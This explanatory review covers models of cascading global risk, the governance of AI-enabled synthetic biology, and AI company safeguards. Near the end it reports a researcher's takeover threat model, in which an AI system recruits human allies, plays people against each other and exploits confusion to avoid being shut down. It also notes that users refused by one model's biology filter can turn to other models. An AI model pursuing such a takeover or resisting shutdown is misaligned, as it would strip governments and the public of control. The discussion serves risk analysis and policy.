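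A modeller can also have a good reason to assume a cascade, such as estimating the size of a disaster. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) estimates the worldwide financial losses from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, and states that it assumes a system-wide failure is already under way. That assumption wouldn't work for Undheim and Ahmad, who wanted to know how many hazards it takes to start a cascade.

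### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, which also developed the polycrisis framework, has built a model that starts from the links between systems. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) divides the world into 11 systems, including the economy, world order, food, energy, health and information technology. Each system has three to five possible states. Health, for example, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. Combining one state from each system gives about 4.05 million possible scenarios.

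The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how each state would affect the states of the other systems in 2040, on a scale from −3 (inhibits) to +3 (promotes). For instance, they gave a +3 to the influence of widespread state failure on the fragmentation of world order. For any one cause, the scores across another system's possible states must add up to zero, so a positive score for one state has to be offset by negative scores for others.

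Cross-impact balance analysis then looks for self-reinforcing scenarios. For each system, it adds up the influence that every possible state receives from the rest of the scenario. If the chosen state has the highest total in all 11 systems, the scenario is stable. Otherwise, the method changes one or more systems to the states with the highest totals and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stable scenario.

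In the August 2025 version, only 11 scenarios were stable. Nine of them describe similar futures of inequality, authoritarianism and violence, which the team calls "Illiberal Decline". Over three million unstable scenarios lead to these nine. About half a million lead to "Mad Max", a general collapse, and only about ten thousand lead to "Hope", which has strong democracy, shared growth and better technology.

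These figures depend on the update procedure. The August 2025 version updated all the inconsistent systems at once. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes a version that updates only the most inconsistent system and forbids impossible jumps. In that version, the number of scenarios leading to Hope rose to about 52,000, but the collapse scenario had also changed, so the new rule may not explain the whole increase. By August 2026 the number was about 67,000 (Homer-Dixon, 2026, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*), and the model had ten stable scenarios.

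For that update, the team also explained its quantitative model to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had Claude produce its own scores. About 86 percent were within one point of the team's, but Claude's scores led to six stable scenarios instead of ten. Five were bad and one was nearly identical to Hope. The hopeful outcome therefore appeared with both sets of scores, but this was not a fully independent check because Claude had learned the model's structure from the team.

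The Polycrisis Core Model has an important advantage over Undheim and Ahmad's model. Its builders score each link separately and calculate the outcome from those scores, so a critic can change a disputed score and see how the outcome changes. The model also allows good developments to reinforce each other and last, whereas Undheim and Ahmad build an eventual decline into every combined run, however fast the early growth.

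The model also has serious weaknesses. Its scores record how confident the team is in an influence, not how large the influence is, so they don't supply the missing measure of amplification. It has no real timeline. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a commentary on a webinar by Homer-Dixon, notes that the steps towards stability are only an analogue of time, and reports that he called the model "somewhat crude". In this reference's own analysis, the number of scenarios that lead to an outcome isn't its probability, because the 4.05 million starting points aren't equally likely.

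The model only partly supports Undheim's argument. Interactions determine the outcome, but mostly by keeping the world in a bad condition that people survive. In the August 2026 version, today's world drifts towards deterioration rather than collapse if nobody intervenes. The model does not include extinction as a possible state, so it can't be used to estimate how many hazards would cause it.

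## The literature review on AI and synthetic biology

Undheim's survey respondents worried most about AI combined with biotechnology, and he and Ahmad assumed in their model that the two would end in decline together. Neither study addresses how to respond to this danger. Undheim (2024) turned to existing research for an answer in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*. Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of organisms and biological parts for a purpose, and he reviewed which ways of governing it were emerging as best practice now that AI had entered the field.

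In the review, Undheim calls AI-enabled synthetic biology both a catalyst for risk, because people could use it to create novel organisms, and a way to reduce risk, because it could help detect pathogens. He doubts that AI will make biology easy. "AI fanatics", as he calls them, would reply that AI systems will devise better methods than human experts once the present barriers are gone. He allows that better AI might overcome enough of those barriers to transform the field anyway.

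His more immediate concern is wider access to the means of developing pathogens. People who worked on biological risk used to assume that only highly advanced laboratories could develop them, but generative AI makes expert knowledge easier to find, and companies now offer laboratory services on demand. This is an example of what he means by one risk amplifying another, since AI does no biological harm by itself but may increase the number of people who could.

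### What he found in the literature

Undheim found only 97 results on Google Scholar when he searched for "generative AI", "synthetic biology" and "governance", but 5,880 when he broadened the first term to "AI". He searched several other databases, read the abstracts of 150 articles, and used their keywords to find more. In all, he considered 653 abstracts and kept 204 sources, 169 of them peer-reviewed papers.

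Of those 169 papers, 81 explicitly discussed the impact of AI on synthetic biology. The other 88 discussed risk but not explicitly risk from AI, which surprised him because several surveyed the newest tools. Only five papers, plus a popular article and an editorial, dealt with generative AI. He suggests that some biologists didn't know what it could do, while others thought it unimportant or regarded it as just another research tool. Timing is a simpler explanation for why there were so few. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and he finished the review little more than a year later, so few studies of it could have got through peer review.

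The counts support Undheim's complaint that specialists study connected dangers separately. They aren't evidence that the dangers amplify each other, since a neglected interaction may still be weak. The sample also includes 114 papers from science and engineering journals, but only nine from social science and humanities journals and nine from management journals, which is too few to conclude much about government and business.

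### Four hypotheses

Undheim used the literature to assess four hypotheses. One concerns dual-use research of concern (DURC), legitimate research that people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The term also covers the oversight rules for such research.

| Hypothesis | Undheim's verdict |
|---|---|
| A literature on the impact of AI-enabled synthetic biology is beginning to appear | Partial support. The literature is new, but it has little evidence on whether generative AI makes a big difference |
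| Active stewardship is emerging as best practice | More support. Command from the top is not sufficient |
| Most or all AI development should immediately come under the DURC regime | Some support. The regime itself needs updating |
| Industrial biomanufacturing could grow beyond the microscale within about a decade | Some support. It depends on innovations that had not yet arrived |

None of the four failed, and Undheim didn't say in advance what would have counted against them. He also said the research aimed to show that early warning systems could leave "a reasonable scope for innovation", which is closer to defending a position than testing it.

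In the reviewed papers, many scholars recommend stewardship, which here means steering research through standards, professional norms and funding, with less reliance on orders and bans. The review does not compare accidents or misuse under different systems of oversight, so its verdict on stewardship does not establish that this approach works better than the alternatives.

The DURC hypothesis would have the largest consequences because, taken literally, it would put a company's translation software under rules written for dangerous biology. Undheim retreats from this, noting that in some ways all research is dual-use and that strict compliance with outdated laws can hold back useful work. He traces the DURC regime to a 2003 report and wants a review to start immediately, though he expected the threat to become clear only after a few years. This is a good reason to update the rules, but it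 does little to justify extending them to most of AI.

Undheim's more concrete reason for an update is that the main American biosafety manual, which is 574 pages long, and its World Health Organization counterpart both omitted AI precautions. The American manual is advisory, but laboratories elsewhere treat it as the international standard because they have no better one. Undheim worried that AI could tempt ordinary laboratories to take on work meant for more secure ones, especially in countries with weak supervision.

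### Six levels and four types of governance

Undheim's main proposal is a grid with six levels of governance: global, national, corporate, laboratory, scientist and citizen. At each level he distinguishes four types. Precautionary governance relies on binding rules and approvals, and stewardship on softer standards and norms. Bottom-up governance lets the people involved adapt their own practice, for example through periodic reviews or public participation. Laissez-faire governance leaves most decisions to industry and individuals. Undheim thinks each level needs some of all four types, though it may favour one.

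The screening of DNA orders connects the corporate, laboratory and individual levels. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. Undheim lists this check as a precautionary measure at the corporate level, where an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a common protocol. At the laboratory level, he lists screening under stewardship, next to professional certification. For individual scientists, he includes a shared screening mechanism from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the norm of flagging problems.

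His grid doesn't include screening at the national or global level, although he writes elsewhere in the review that stronger screening might be needed. Those levels matter because a voluntary consortium binds only its members. A government could require every supplier in the country to screen, and an international agreement could stop buyers from avoiding screening by ordering abroad.

### Whack-a-mole

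Undheim uses a modified game of whack-a-mole as a metaphor for controlling risk. In the arcade game, a player hits toy moles with a mallet as they pop up, and its name usually refers to a futile effort in which each solved problem gives way to another. In Undheim's version, many players hold small mallets, which stand for laws, rules, norms and votes, and they must hit every level at the same time to keep the risk down.

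DNA screening is again an example of his point. Laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, which leaves no order for a supplier to check. Strict screening by suppliers may therefore move the problem to the laboratory level, where someone else has to deal with it.

But pressure at one level may still help without pressure at all the others. Biosecurity specialists also speak of a "web of prevention", in which the remaining layers still protect people when one fails. On this view, screening by most suppliers makes misuse harder even if governments do nothing, and each added layer helps further. Undheim's version seems right for an adversary who looks for the weakest point and can easily reach it, while the web is a better description when getting around each layer takes time, money or skill. He offers no evidence on which situation is more common.

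He also uses the metaphor in its ordinary sense, writing that as soon as one problem is fixed another will appear. A stream of new problems requires an institution that can respond quickly, whereas simultaneous pressure requires standing coordination between governments, companies and laboratories. His closing advice, borrowed from the game's inventor, is to keep a relaxed gaze on the centre of the board, but it is hard to see how a health ministry would apply this.

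The framework leaves open the ministry's practical questions of which level should act first, who should pay, and who decides when two types of governance conflict, though Undheim recognises that soft law may delay hard law. He also gives no measure of success, such as the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen. Almost any policy fits one of the grid's 24 combinations of level and type, so the grid is more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a plan.

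The method also has limits. Undheim is the review's only author, and he chose reports from agencies, think tanks and consultancies by what he calls "subjective review". He acknowledges that someone repeating his searches might get slightly different results. A second reviewer who screened the same abstracts independently could have shown how much the selection depended on his judgement.

### What biosecurity experts recommended

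In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem with a Delphi study. They contacted 25 specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Thirteen gave interviews, twelve answered the surveys and ten joined the workshops. The researchers collected the answers between February and August 2024 and published the article in April 2026, so the panel was judging much older AI systems than those in use at publication.

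The panel agreed that biosafety law was sufficient in 2024 but would not keep pace with synthetic biology. Eight of the twelve survey participants, who work on biosecurity, thought that synthetic biological weapons might become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years. But in a ranking of biological threats, they were most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens and least concerned about the deliberate release of genetically modified ones. Undheim's respondents had worried most about AI and biotechnology together, though the two groups answered different questions.

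Sabra and colleagues didn't invite any AI specialists, and they concede that one might have been an asset. This matters because they cite Undheim in a dispute over whether language models and biological design tools pose separate risks. Language models mainly lower barriers for people with little expertise, while biological design tools extend what skilled users can do. Some researchers, including Undheim, stress the "cascade" risks of using both together, while others treat the two as largely separate problems. Regulators can write rules for each kind of tool if the risks are separate, but if the risks multiply, they also have to consider what someone could do with both. Biosecurity experts alone can't determine how large that combined effect is.

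Sabra and colleagues adopt Undheim's four types of governance in their literature review, but note that the right balance between them remains unclear. Their own framework is a repeating cycle of four steps: raise awareness, improve training and monitoring, make regulation more adaptable, and strengthen international treaties, especially the Biological Weapons Convention. The panel ranked awareness and training as the most effective measure, which gives governments slightly more guidance on where to start than Undheim does. However, the researchers also call all four steps equally important, describe the best entry point as uncertain, and leave identifying the responsible bodies to future work.

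They attribute part of the difficulty to a disagreement over law. Some American and international experts want binding rules and compulsory evaluations of AI models. Many German scholars prefer self-regulation by scientists, partly because the German constitution protects freedom of research. No cases of misuse have been confirmed, which weakens the political case for preventive laws, but a government that waits for the first case might act too late.

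### Safeguards in current AI models

AI companies have meanwhile introduced controls that both studies barely discuss. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to route certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave a small group of approved users access to Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

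Anthropic's biology filter was deliberately broad at first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses, with advice from internal and external experts. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the update substantially reduced false positives, or harmless requests that the filter blocked.

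Anthropic kept the two versions when it updated the model in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its additional safeguards keep it from doing certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use fields such as biology.

In Undheim's grid, these are precautionary measures at the corporate level. His framework lacks a way to tell whether such measures are working, but a company can check these by counting the harmless requests it blocks and testing how often people get past the filter. It needs both checks, because a filter that blocked nothing would have no false positives.

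The whack-a-mole problem remains, because Anthropic's rules apply only to Anthropic's models. If one company refuses a user, that user can try another, or download a model and run it without the developer's filter. Only governments could set minimum rules for every developer, and even they would struggle to enforce them on models that people had already downloaded.

### The date of runaway AI

These safeguards exist because capable AI arrived much sooner than in Undheim's scenario. In the summary that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative published with the survey, AI systems lack general intelligence until an abrupt change around 2050.

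Researchers disagree about what counts as general intelligence, but this premise was hard to defend by late 2026. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable model for technical work, with advances in coding, finance and the sciences. A model that works across such different fields is already fairly general, more than twenty years before Undheim's date.

The date when AI becomes dangerous also affects which risks could combine. In Undheim's scenarios, the first laboratory leak happens in 2047 and the regional war begins in 2055. If AI becomes dangerous in the 2020s, it will do so amid today's wars and political divisions, long before either event.

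Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody who wants to stop them can, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

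Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The second figure is higher because a system could have that power without using it. Both figures are one expert's judgement, and other specialists would give very different numbers.

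If Christiano is right, a single technology could cause an existential catastrophe before most of Undheim's cascades had time to develop. But the route he describes overlaps with Undheim's runaway AI scenario, in which the systems become unstoppable "not alone, but as a hybrid collaboration" with people who support them. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano argued an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Distrust that had built up for other reasons would make that confusion worse.

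Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower transformation, because people and organisations take time to change however capable AI becomes. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, close to the one Undheim and Ahmad recommend, in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part. Their disagreement with Christiano turns on whether slow institutions would also slow an AI system that was trying to get round them. If not, resilience could limit the damage from lesser failures but might not prevent a takeover.

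Those lesser failures matter more as companies build AI into essential services. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If power companies, hospitals and banks came to rely on the same few models, one fault could disrupt all of them at once. Staff who could still run a power grid by hand would help then, and also after a cyberattack or a storm.
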